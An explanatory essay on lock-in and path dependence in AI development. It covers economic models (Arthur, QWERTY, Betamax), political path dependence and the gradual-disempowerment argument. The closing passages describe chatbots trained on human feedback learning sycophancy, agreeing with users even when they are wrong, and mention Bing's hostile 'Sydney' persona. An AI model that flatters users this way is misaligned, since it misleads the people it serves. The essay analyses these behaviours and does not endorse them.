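# Lock-in in AI development, and whether it can be reversed

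## What lock-in means and what would count as reversing it

Lock-in means that a market, a technology or a whole society has settled on one course and can leave it only with difficulty. Economists have long used the term for products and technical standards. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now also use it for the possibility that choices people make while building the first very capable AI systems will settle who holds power, and which values they act on, for a long time afterwards. A handful of frontier AI companies, which train some of the most capable AI models in existence, make many of those choices under pressure from investors, governments and one another. The term covers three separate questions that are easy to confuse: whether these companies' course is already hard to leave, whether their incentives pass to the companies and AI systems that come next, and whether anyone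 could stop or redirect AI development as a whole.

### Persistence, path dependence and lock-in

Some things last merely because whatever produced them is still at work, which we can call mere persistence. A fishing village stays a fishing village as long as there are fish in the bay, and if a flood destroyed it, people would probably build another on the same spot. Its existence today doesn't depend on how it began.

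Path dependence means that the outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Richmond, Virginia, stands at the falls of the James River, where colonial traders had to carry their cargo overland. Freight no longer moves that way, yet Bleakley and Lin (2015) report in *History and the Sizes of Cities* that towns at such carrying places did not shrink relative to comparable places once the advantage had gone. Leftover buildings and roads do not seem to be the reason, since these towns have about as much of both as other cities of their size. Bleakley and Lin instead point to increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. People move to Richmond because other people live there. Many sites could support a city of that size today, and the old need to carry cargo around river falls helped decide which ones did.

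In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) describes lock-in as one choice becoming better than any other because enough people have already made it. Which side of the road people drive on is an example. Before a country has a rule, drivers could settle on either side. Once nearly everyone keeps to the right, a driver who prefers the left gains nothing by switching alone and risks a collision. Leaving then takes a coordinated switch, in which many parties change together because none gains by changing alone.

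### Lock-in at the scale of a civilisation

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave the word a more general definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. By their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having any real probability. The uncertainty is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows how such histories tend to go.

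Human extinction is a lock-in event by this test. So is a future in which many independent groups set out into space in different directions and can never again coordinate. Nobody has to intend that second outcome, and much may still change after it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most concerned with "global value lock-in", an event before which powerful actors might adopt any of many different values, and after which they all hold values from a much smaller set and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside it.

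Other definitions differ in how difficult reversal must be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies the word to choices that have become difficult to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, reserves it for past choices that put the alternatives effectively out of reach, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. The strictest definition rules out reversing lock-in by definition. Under a definition in terms of probability, a locked-in course can still change but probably won't.

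That gap between "can't" and "won't" is why the philosopher William MacAskill would rather use another term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he objects that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody is able to escape. Picture instead a ruling group that shapes society to its liking and keeps it that way indefinitely. Its members could change their minds on any given morning. They never do. MacAskill regards such cases as central, and a definition built on impossibility leaves them out. His "persistent path-dependence" has three conditions:

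- the effect could easily not have occurred, had history gone differently;
- it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, assuming that life is long;
- it changes, in a predictable direction, how valuable we should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

Richmond meets the first condition and presumably fails the other two. MacAskill concedes that there is no clear boundary between lock-in and strong path dependence, because no set amount of uncertainty counts as "notable". He still thinks the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is the best one available.

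Neither term implies that the outcome is bad. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that people might want basic human rights to hold predictably for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever taking hold. An institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill's example is the United States Constitution, whose liberal values have lasted, in modified but recognisable form, for over 250 years. A path meant to protect people cannot do so if anyone can reverse it at any time. One weakness of the probability definition, which its inventors admit, is that it groups a rash decision to freeze someone's current best guess with a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind.

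### Years and millennia

The road rule may last a century. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write about value lock-in that lasts at least millions of years. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how AI might cause lock-in, discusses lock-in lasting centuries, millennia or longer. We can learn little about lock-in on one of these timescales from evidence about another.

Page distinguishes between outcome-dependent and equilibrium-dependent processes. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened before. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the past. Every equilibrium-dependent process is also outcome-dependent, but the reverse is not always true. Page's example is the westward expansion of the United States. Which regions gained population in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, but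 Americans may have eventually reached California regardless of those earlier moves. Similarly, even solid evidence that businesses cannot easily leave their AI supplier this year does not settle whether the choice of supplier will matter in fifty years. Optimists can just as easily make the same error if they assume that future regimes will fall because most past regimes that were meant to last forever did, since AGI might change the conditions under which those regimes fell.

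MacAskill proposes a way for short-term entrenchment to become permanent, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably hold power for 10 years, and use those years to make a further 20 very probable, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. Seventeen such terms add up to more than a million years. But if the leaders have a 90% chance of keeping power through each term, their chance of keeping it through all seventeen is about 17%. At 99% per term, it is about 84%. Short-term entrenchment therefore becomes permanent only if each term is nearly certain, or if the later, longer terms are safer than the early ones. Whether AI could make leaders' hold on power so reliable is a separate question.

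### Misaligned institutions and how they reproduce

An institution is an organisation or a lasting set of rules, such as a company, a state or a market, together with its incentives. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) uses a narrower definition from the economist Douglass North, in which institutions are the constraints people devise to structure their dealings, namely laws, norms and the means of enforcing them. Both definitions emphasise incentives. On North's approach, a contract discourages betrayal by raising the penalty for it, without making anyone more trustworthy.

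A misaligned institution is one whose incentives steer it away from its stated purpose or from the interests of the people it affects. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens on a social media platform. A user wants meaningful connection, but the recommendation software measures only engagement, the company tracks daily active users, and the market looks at quarterly revenue. Each measure is a reasonable stand-in for the one before it, but the last no longer reflects whether the user finds connection. This can happen without anyone intending to harm the user.

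In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply the word to economies and states as well as to AI. They consider today's large systems fairly well aligned but worry that this alignment could gradually weaken.

Institutional reproduction occurs when an institution causes later institutions, or AI systems, to share its incentives, habits or goals. This happens most obviously when staff leave, start or join another organisation, and bring their sense of how an organisation normally runs, including what to measure, whom to hire and how much risk is acceptable.

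Rivalry can have the same effect without anyone changing jobs. Competitors may imitate a successful organisation. Founders may also set up a new one to oppose it, find that they need the same money and speed to compete, and within a few years face the same incentives. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that those who resist pressure to replace human workers and decision-makers with AI will eventually lose their place to those who do not. This argument assumes fierce competition. Those with protected funding may resist for a long time, and so may everyone if a law binds them all.

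An institution can also build AI that keeps pursuing the institution's goals. Edelman and colleagues argue that an AI system perfectly aligned with the organisation operating it can still do damage if the organisation's goals conflict with those of everyone else. Engineers usually count such a system as a success because it does exactly what its operator intends. Kulveit and colleagues add that where a social system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

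### Telling inheritance from a common cause

Two institutions can resemble each other because the same investors, laws or customers shaped both, even if neither influenced the other. This common-cause explanation competes with every explanation based on reproduction. It most resembles the rivalry explanation, since both involve shared pressure. The cause is common if the later company would have faced the same pressure had the earlier one never existed. If the earlier company created the pressure, for example by starting a race that others then had to join, it reproduced itself.

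If people carry bad habits from one company to the next, a better charter or different founders could stop them from spreading. If the market imposes those habits, replacing one company achieves little, and only a change to the market or the law will help.

Biologists have faced the same problem since Darwin. Sharks and dolphins share a torpedo shape, and the likeness is nearly worthless as evidence of common ancestry, because natural selection would favour that shape in any large aquatic predator. Humans and monkeys share a tailbone. As Sober (2010), in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin*, explains, this is good evidence of common ancestry precisely because the human tailbone is useless. Sober (2024), in *Common Ancestry*, assesses the idea with the Law of Likelihood, the principle that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. The strength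 of the evidence is a ratio:

P(shared feature | inheritance) ÷ P(shared feature | common pressure alone)

Suppose, using invented figures, that pressure alone would produce a feature nine times in ten. Finding it in both organisations can then multiply the odds of inheritance by at most 1.11, because the probability of seeing the feature if it was inherited cannot exceed 1. If pressure alone would produce it once in a hundred, the odds can rise up to a hundredfold. A shared pursuit of revenue is therefore almost no evidence that one AI company got its character from another, while a shared oddity, such as a pointless approval step or a peculiar job title, is much better evidence.

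Inherited quirks show that traits passed between two organisations, but not that the dangerous incentives were among them. Even without inheritance, competition would tend to produce the features that matter most, such as a drive to grow or a habit of cutting safety work when a rival gets ahead.

A better test compares people from different places in the same surroundings. Fisman and Miguel (2007) did this in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, using the parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let the diplomats ignore the fines, and they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid between November 1997 and the end of that year. Egypt's diplomats averaged about 141 unpaid violations each per year, while those from Scandinavia, Canada and Japan had none. Across 149 countries, diplomats from places that surveys rated as more corrupt had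 significantly more unpaid violations. There were exceptions (Kuwait had the worst record without ranking badly for corruption), but diplomats had clearly brought habits with them from home.

Then the city began to confiscate the diplomatic plates of repeat offenders, and violations fell by about 98%. Fisman and Miguel conclude that enforcement had a larger effect in this setting than the differences in norms between countries. Before the confiscations, violations had risen the longer diplomats stayed in New York, particularly among those from low-corruption countries, who drifted towards the local practice of ignoring the rules.

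The same design used to study diplomats' parking could be applied to AI companies, though founders differ from diplomats and corporate strategy is very different from a parking habit. Researchers could compare companies in the same market, some with leaders from an earlier AI company, as Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and some without. Behaviour that differs according to where the leaders came from points to inheritance from the earlier company. If a new law then changes the behaviour of all the companies in the same way, incentives were keeping the old behaviour in place, wherever it first came from.

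### Three kinds of reversal

People who say that a path can or cannot be reversed may be talking about stopping it, redirecting it, or undoing its effects. Stopping it means that companies no longer train more capable models, either temporarily or permanently. Redirecting it means that development continues, but towards different ends or under different rules. Undoing its effects means restoring what has already changed, such as skills that workers have lost or public powers that have moved to private control.

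Climate policy distinguishes between redirecting a trend and undoing its effects more carefully than most writing on AI does. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, a glossary from the United Nations' climate science panel, defines "shifting development pathways" as transitions that redirect existing trends, and separately defines a "sink" as anything that removes a greenhouse gas from the atmosphere. When a country closes its last coal plant, it stops emitting carbon dioxide from coal, but the carbon dioxide from its old plants is still in the air.

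Each kind of reversal has its own switching cost, the expense or difficulty of leaving an established option for another, and success at one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a company that halts training for a month and then resumes has stopped without redirecting anything. Removing the original cause of a path also doesn't necessarily undo the result. Air traffic moved from Berlin to Frankfurt when Germany was divided after the Second World War, and Bleakley and Lin cite research which found that the move was permanent, even though Germany reunified in 1990.

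## Economic models of lock-in and the cost of leaving

People who are free, rational and well informed can still end up with an option that is very hard to leave. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen with a model simple enough to work through by hand, which he first set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Arthur writes in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years. Economists usually cite the later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

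### Two technologies and a wandering lead

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each makes a permanent choice on arrival. Half of them, the R-adopters, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-adopters, prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, because experience from using them leads to better versions. Arthur imagines an observer who knows everything in the model except the order in which adopters will arrive, which represents the small accidents of history.

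Some invented numbers make this concrete. An R-adopter values A at 10 and B at 7, an S-adopter values A at 7 and B at 10, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. If nA and nB are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | 10 + 0.1 × nA | 7 + 0.1 × nB |
| S-adopter | 7 + 0.1 × nA | 10 + 0.1 × nB |

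At first each type follows its own taste. A's lead (nA minus nB) rises by one with each R-adopter and falls by one with each S-adopter, so it wanders like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Once A leads by more than 30, the extra adopters are worth more than 3 to an S-adopter, which outweighs the original preference for B. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, this barrier is the strength of the adopter's preference divided by the gain from each earlier adopter, here 3 ÷ 0.1. Past it, everyone takes A, and each new adoption widens the lead. B has a matching barrier. The randomly wandering lead will eventually cross one of the two, with these numbers after between 900 and 1,000 adoptions on average, but the observer cannot predict which.

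Lock-in does not happen if a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites, so the next customer chooses another source of energy. In this version of the model, any lead one technology gains keeps shrinking back towards zero, and the two technologies share the market whatever order customers arrive in.

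Chance matters this much only when the two sides are closely matched. If 55% of newcomers were R-adopters instead of 50%, B would win less than one time in 400. So lock-in alone is not evidence that history could easily have gone the other way.

### What it costs to go back

Suppose A's lead has reached 100. An S-adopter now gets 7 more from A than from B, and an R-adopter gets 13 more. To revive B, a government must offer a subsidy of more than 7 to win the next S-adopter and more than 13 to win an R-adopter. A subsidy of 10 wins only the S-adopters. R-adopters arrive just as often and still choose A, so the lead stays near 100 on average.

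If the subsidy is large enough that every newcomer takes B, 70 adoptions cut A's lead to 30 and make it possible again for B to win. But if the government stops paying at that point, A still wins at least 98 times in 100. To give B an even chance, the government would have to keep paying until the lead is zero.

The table below shows the cost of returning to a lead of 30 from different starting points, assuming that the government pays each newcomer only just enough and that the two types keep arriving in equal numbers.

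| A's lead when the subsidy starts | Subsidy to win an S-adopter | Subsidy to win an R-adopter | Adoptions of B needed | Total cost, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | over 2 | over 8 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 | over 7 | over 13 | 70 | 460 |
| 200 | over 17 | over 23 | 170 | 1,960 |

The cost of reversing lock-in grows with delay, and it grows faster than A's lead. Doubling the lead from 100 to 200 more than quadruples the cost, because the government must win over more newcomers and pay each of them more. Acting early costs much less. A subsidy of just 1 for B, paid from the first adopter onward, raises B's chance of winning from one in two to about two in three. The same subsidy has no effect if the government introduces it after A's lead has passed 40.

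(Delay here means further adoptions, not the passing of time. If nobody adopted anything for five years, the price would stay where it was.)

Arthur concluded that lock-in is "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies". He also warned in an earlier paper that a government trying to keep two competing technologies in balance has little room for error, because a small subsidy doesn't help the losing technology and a large one drives out the winner. The best time to intervene is at the start, but officials then know least about which technology will turn out better. Paying to explore many unpopular options also has costs.

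Lock-in can also be reversed without subsidies. If engineers improved B enough to make it worth 14 more to everyone, newcomers would choose B even when A led by 100. Much of the later debate among economists was about how often this happens in real markets.

### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gave the theory its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter in the 1860s whose metal arms jammed when a typist struck neighbouring ones in quick succession. He rearranged the keys to reduce the jamming, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington completed the layout in 1873. It had little hold on the market at first. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 such machines in the United States, and rivals were already selling designs that had no arms to jam. Some of these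 used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that are enough to spell over 70% of English words.

In the late 1880s, the inventors of touch typing developed it on Remington's keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which led more typists to learn the same keyboard. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too, although the jamming that had led to the layout was by then no longer a reason to keep it.

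David attributes the lock-in to three conditions. The parts of the system were interrelated, since a typewriter was useful only to an office that could find someone trained on its layout. There were economies of scale, because the system became cheaper to use as more people joined it. And investment was nearly irreversible. A manufacturer could rearrange the keys at little cost, but a typist could not easily retrain her fingers, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Arthur's model contains only the economies of scale and, in a crude form, the irreversibility. David's conditions better explain why a standard can outlast every machine built to it, as railway gauges often have, because people replace worn-out parts one at a time and each new part has to fit the old ones.

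David also made the stronger claim that competition had standardised the industry on "the wrong system". In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout designed for speed, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Puffert (2008) reviews the dispute in the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* and accepts much of their case. The experiments were dubious, and Liebowitz and Margolis cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. The design expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Even at 10%, retraining the world's typists would probably cost more than it gained.

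David's claim that history determined which keyboard won is better supported. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that makers of rival keyboards could have taught buyers to type on them. Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that the makers did so in the years when it mattered, whereas David showed that independent schools were teaching QWERTY. The keyboard is therefore decent evidence that the effects of an early accident can last for more than a century, though it is poor evidence that such accidents do great harm.

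### Would someone have fixed it?

The quarrel led Liebowitz and Margolis to a more general objection. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995), they divide path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but they do no harm. A country that drives on the right has lost nothing by not driving on the left.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out badly and is costly to undo, but nobody could have known better at the time.
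- Third-degree: the choice turns out badly, and a feasible way to avoid or correct it exists or existed. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an error remediable.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the two milder forms of path dependence are common. They argue that only a remediable error would show that markets fail, and that writers on path dependence tend to make claims of such failure sound plausible by using examples of the milder forms.

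They test the claim on another of Arthur's examples, in which every adopter has the same tastes. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, and the payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. The payoff from technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A even better for later adopters, so nobody ever tries B. After 40 adoptions, the payoff from A is 14, but the payoff from B would have been 16 if those adopters had chosen it instead.

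Liebowitz and Margolis argue that whether the mistake can be remedied depends on who knows the figures. If nobody does, it is unfortunate but can't be remedied. If all the adopters do, and each one's payoff depends on how many eventually join, they can see that B will be better and choose it together. If only a few people know, they can profit by buying the rights to B while it looks worthless, selling it below cost to the first adopters, and raising the price once it has caught on. A landowner who wants a town to grow on her land can do the same by offering low rents to the first firms that arrive. On this argument, if people know about an error that can be fixed, somebody will usually fix it for the profit.

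Their main evidence is the history of video recorders. Sony began selling its Betamax machine in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. The rival VHS format used a bigger cassette, which held more tape. In the summer of 1977 the American company RCA launched a VHS machine that could record for four hours, long enough for a football game, when Betamax could record for only two. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by mid-1979 it was doing so by more than two to one. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Betamax had lost its early lead, in a market with increasing returns, to a product that buyers liked better.

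That supports Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, though not completely. Puffert cites research by the business scholar Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it. Positive feedback did operate, but it favoured the challenger. The case shows that a well-funded company with a visibly better product can reverse a lead when most households have yet to buy any recorder.

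David (1999) replies in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that the argument about unclaimed profits is circular, because it assumes that markets correct their failures in order to show that they have not failed. Given what everyone else has already chosen, a profitable choice for one firm may not be the best one for everyone together. David also argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who believe the market found the best outcome, since economic theory gives no reason to expect that outcome where there are strong increasing returns.

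His most useful point is that patching a bad system may well be cheaper than replacing it at any given moment, but the cost of the patches adds up. The world was then spending an estimated $300 billion on the "millennium bug", the fault in old software that stored years as two digits. Someone who looks only at today's choice, and treats yesterday's mistakes as given, will never count that money as a cost of the original design.

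Puffert takes a middle position. He grants that foresight and profit-seeking can steer a process, but most cases that interest economic historians involve people who could not foresee the payoffs, and foresight is worst for new technologies. He also offers a possible example of a remediable error. British railways hauled coal in tiny, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society. Nobody made the switch because the mines and other users owned the wagons, the law obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay heavy compensation, and the savings would come only after most of the small wagons were gone. The small wagons disappeared after the state took over both the mines and the railways.

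Scott did not work out what changing the law earlier would have cost, so Puffert leaves open whether the wagons pass Liebowitz and Margolis's test. Liebowitz and Margolis count the difficulty of organising a change as a cost like any other, so they would not call a bad system inefficient if it survives because nobody can get the parties to agree. That rule is sensible for an official deciding whether to intervene, since the official faces the same costs. But it makes "no remediable error" a much weaker reassurance than it sounds, because people can all behave efficiently and still be stuck with something they all regret.

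### Why politics corrects itself less than markets do

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that political arrangements are unusually prone to increasing returns and unusually hard to reverse. Even readers who trust markets to correct themselves therefore have less reason to trust governments and laws to do so. Like new technologies, institutions are expensive to set up, people learn to work within them, and everyone gains by fitting in with what others do. Pierson also cites Douglass North's remark that people will invest in becoming good pirates if institutions reward piracy.

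Politics adds authority. A company with a popular product usually can't forbid its customers to leave, but those who win power can change the rules and use the new rules to win more power. Pierson argues that a small early advantage can widen in this way until open conflict disappears, because the weaker side no longer thinks a fight is worthwhile. From outside, that looks like consent. In Arthur's model, the leading technology gets better with use, but it can't make the other one harder to choose.

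The usual ways of correcting mistakes are also weaker in politics than in markets. A badly run ministry has no competitor to take over its work, the way a better firm takes customers from a badly run one. Firms can quickly see from prices that something is wrong, but voters often cannot tell whether a policy has failed, or which part of it was at fault. Politicians also have reason to put off switching, because the costs come before the next election and the benefits come after it. Pierson recalls that David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused in 1981 to spend political capital on how to pay for Social Security in 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem." Finally, those who write constitutions and laws often deliberately make them hard to change, either to bind their opponents or to make their own promises believable.

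Pierson also answers Liebowitz and Margolis directly. The correction they describe works when someone can own the better option and charge for it, but nobody can patent a better electoral system or sell shares in an honest civil service. They also take for granted the property rights, patents and capital markets that make such profits possible, which are themselves political institutions that somebody first had to build.

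The evidence in Pierson's paper is weaker than its reasoning. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled at least 1% of Americans (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. That record is impressive, but these were the most successful associations in the country, and more than half of the 40 did not stay that large for fifty years. Their long life alone also does not show that increasing returns were the cause, since they may have persisted without such returns.

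One of Pierson's own footnotes gives a counter-example. Because governments can compel people, they can sometimes coordinate a switch that no market could, as Britain's government did when it moved the country towards metric units. Pierson thinks this was an easy case, because the cost of changing was low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to change at once. Where switching is expensive in itself, he doubts that governments will often be willing or able to force it.

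### How well the models fit AI

Several of the conditions clearly hold for AI. Training a frontier model costs a great deal up front, and each additional customer spreads that cost further. People learn how a particular system behaves and build their own software around it. Chips, data centres, programming tools and engineers' skills have to work together, which is David's interrelatedness. A data centre is also hard to use for anything but computing. A new approach to AI that needed different chips and skills would start far behind, even if it were better in the long run.

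Other assumptions in Arthur's model fit AI badly, and most of these mismatches make lock-in to a single AI company less likely than the model suggests. Arthur assumes that nobody owns the technologies, but AI companies own most of theirs, and a challenger with rich backers can sell below cost to win early customers, as Liebowitz and Margolis describe. The leader can do the same, and technology companies have known the theory for decades. Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems, said that the company launched its programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas".

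In Arthur's model, adopters also choose only once. A business that uses AI can switch suppliers or pay for two. Each customer who switches from A to B cuts A's lead by two, while a new customer who chooses B cuts it by one. Finding out how hard it is to switch in practice requires data on AI use. Increasing returns may also run out. Arthur notes that if additional users eventually stop making a product better, two technologies can share a market indefinitely.

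In the simple model, a choice depends only on past adoptions, but investors and engineers also consider which company or method will win. If enough of them expect the same one to dominate, their money and work help make it dominant. Arthur found that rational expectations of this kind can make lock-in worse.

The models apply less certainly to the course of AI development as a whole. Here the adopters are companies and governments, choosing between fast, competitive development and slower development under shared rules. Small accidents may not have decided between the two. Perhaps nearly everyone preferred fast development from the start, as in Arthur's example where all adopters have the same tastes. Liebowitz and Margolis observe that such a case has lock-in without path dependence, since the result is the same whatever order adopters arrive in. If AI is like that, different founders or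 a different first company would have changed little, and a reformer has to change the payoffs.

Nobody owns B either, so an investor who believes slower development would be better for the world cannot buy it cheaply now and sell it at a profit later. Much of the gain would go to people who have no way to pay for it, including some who are not yet born. The strongest reason to expect markets to correct a bad path therefore mostly doesn't apply here, even if it holds for a choice between two AI products. Pierson's worry applies instead, because companies that grow rich on the present course can spend some of the money on influencing the rules.

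Governments could still attempt a coordinated switch, as Britain's did with metric units. Their chances depend on why companies and states are not slowing down. If each would be content to slow down provided the others did too, a rule that binds them all may be enough. These parties resemble the S-adopters in the worked example, who take A only because so many others have. Parties that would lose heavily even if everyone slowed down are more like the R-adopters, who wanted A all along. They will resist the rule itself, and someone will have to compensate or compel them.

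## The argument that AI frees institutions from needing people

A keyboard layout lasts only as long as people type on it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures also depend on people and serve them largely for that reason, and that AI could end this dependence. People who wanted to change course might then no longer have the means to do so.

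### The chain of premises

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. AI can replace much of that labour and thought, which weakens both kinds of influence.
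4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads to the rest.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people lose the power to command resources or change outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

No AI has to rebel or seek power at any point. Companies, governments and individuals only have to follow their own incentives.

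Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they have jobs. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. If AI can do nearly every cognitive task, workers may have no other work to move on to, and companies would then lose a reason to make what former workers want.

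Competition pushes firms to rely less on people. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and employers owe minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but nothing comparable for software. Expectations alone can speed up the shift. If AI is expected to do accounting in ten years, students stop learning it now and employers stop teaching it, and the resulting shortage of accountants makes AI more necessary. Rising wages may also be a misleading early sign. In a simplified model that the paper bases on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete.

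States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly's account that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. The nearest existing example of a state that needs its citizens less is the "rentier state", which lives on outside income such as oil revenue. Its government needs little tax from its citizens, so they have less influence over it, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. AI could also replace soldiers, whom an oil-rich ruler still needs and who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

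Ideas and customs depend on people too. A belief that ruins its believers tends to die out with them, which has put a rough limit on how harmful a culture can become. That limit weakens once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues see an early case in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can bring out much the same character in Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model. The case is evidence that AI can carry a cultural pattern, but much weaker evidence that AI could sustain one alone, because people did most of the copying.

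### Why the way back gets harder

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a government could always reverse lock-in if it paid enough, because its budget did not depend on which technology was winning. In this argument, people lose the means to reverse lock-in as institutions come to need them less. Strikes work while employers need workers, boycotts need customers with money, and a revolt usually needs soldiers who will change sides. Halting AI development late would not restore this leverage, since the economy could keep running on the AI it already had.

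One system may not correct the problems of another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still eat, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the fix for the economy works only if the state keeps serving people's interests, and it removes one of the state's reasons to do so. One system can also make another worse. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking, and AI companies have a similar motive to resist rules that would cut their future profits.

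Limits on AI usually cost money, and the more a limit costs, the more a company gains by evading it. A country that adopts strict limits alone may end up weaker than its rivals. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that governments may lose the experts they would need to take decisions back, though he supports this with a simulation and no data. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They still think people can intervene. Their suggestions include tracking AI's share of GDP, taxing AI revenue to support human work, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests.

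These are good reasons to expect reversal to become difficult. Whether it becomes nearly impossible depends on how completely AI replaces people and whether people act before that happens.

### From a revenue target to a trained behaviour

The fourth premise is that AI takes on the goals of the institution that builds or runs it. The social media example in Edelman and colleagues shows how this could happen. Investors want revenue, so managers set a target for daily active users, and the product team counts clicks and minutes because it can't observe whether anyone feels connected. Engineers then train the recommendation model to rank posts by predicted engagement. Suppose a message from an old friend holds a user for two minutes, after which she puts her phone down content, while a quarrel between strangers holds her for twelve. The model learns to show her the quarrel, even though nobody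 at the company decided that she should see more quarrels.

More of the same data would not correct the error, because the data record what she did but not why. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who puts career before relationships makes the same visible choices whether the motive is ambition or social pressure. Compulsive scrolling likewise looks just like enthusiasm. Economists have tried to clean up such data, for example by excluding choices people make under the influence of addiction, but someone still has to decide what counts as addiction.

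Chatbots can go wrong in a similar way. Companies commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *Position*, a paper against training AI on aggregated preferences, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, and that raters without expertise judge answers by fluency, confidence and length. Models therefore learn sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when the users are wrong.

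Sycophancy is only weak evidence that the pursuit of revenue itself has shaped the model. A charity that trained a chatbot on the same ratings would probably get the same flattery, because the training method would cause it in both cases. AI companies also treat sycophancy as a defect and try to remove it, as Kazeev and Phan acknowledge, although flattered users may well come back more often. A better test would compare models from companies that use the same training method but earn their money differently, such as through advertising and subscriptions.

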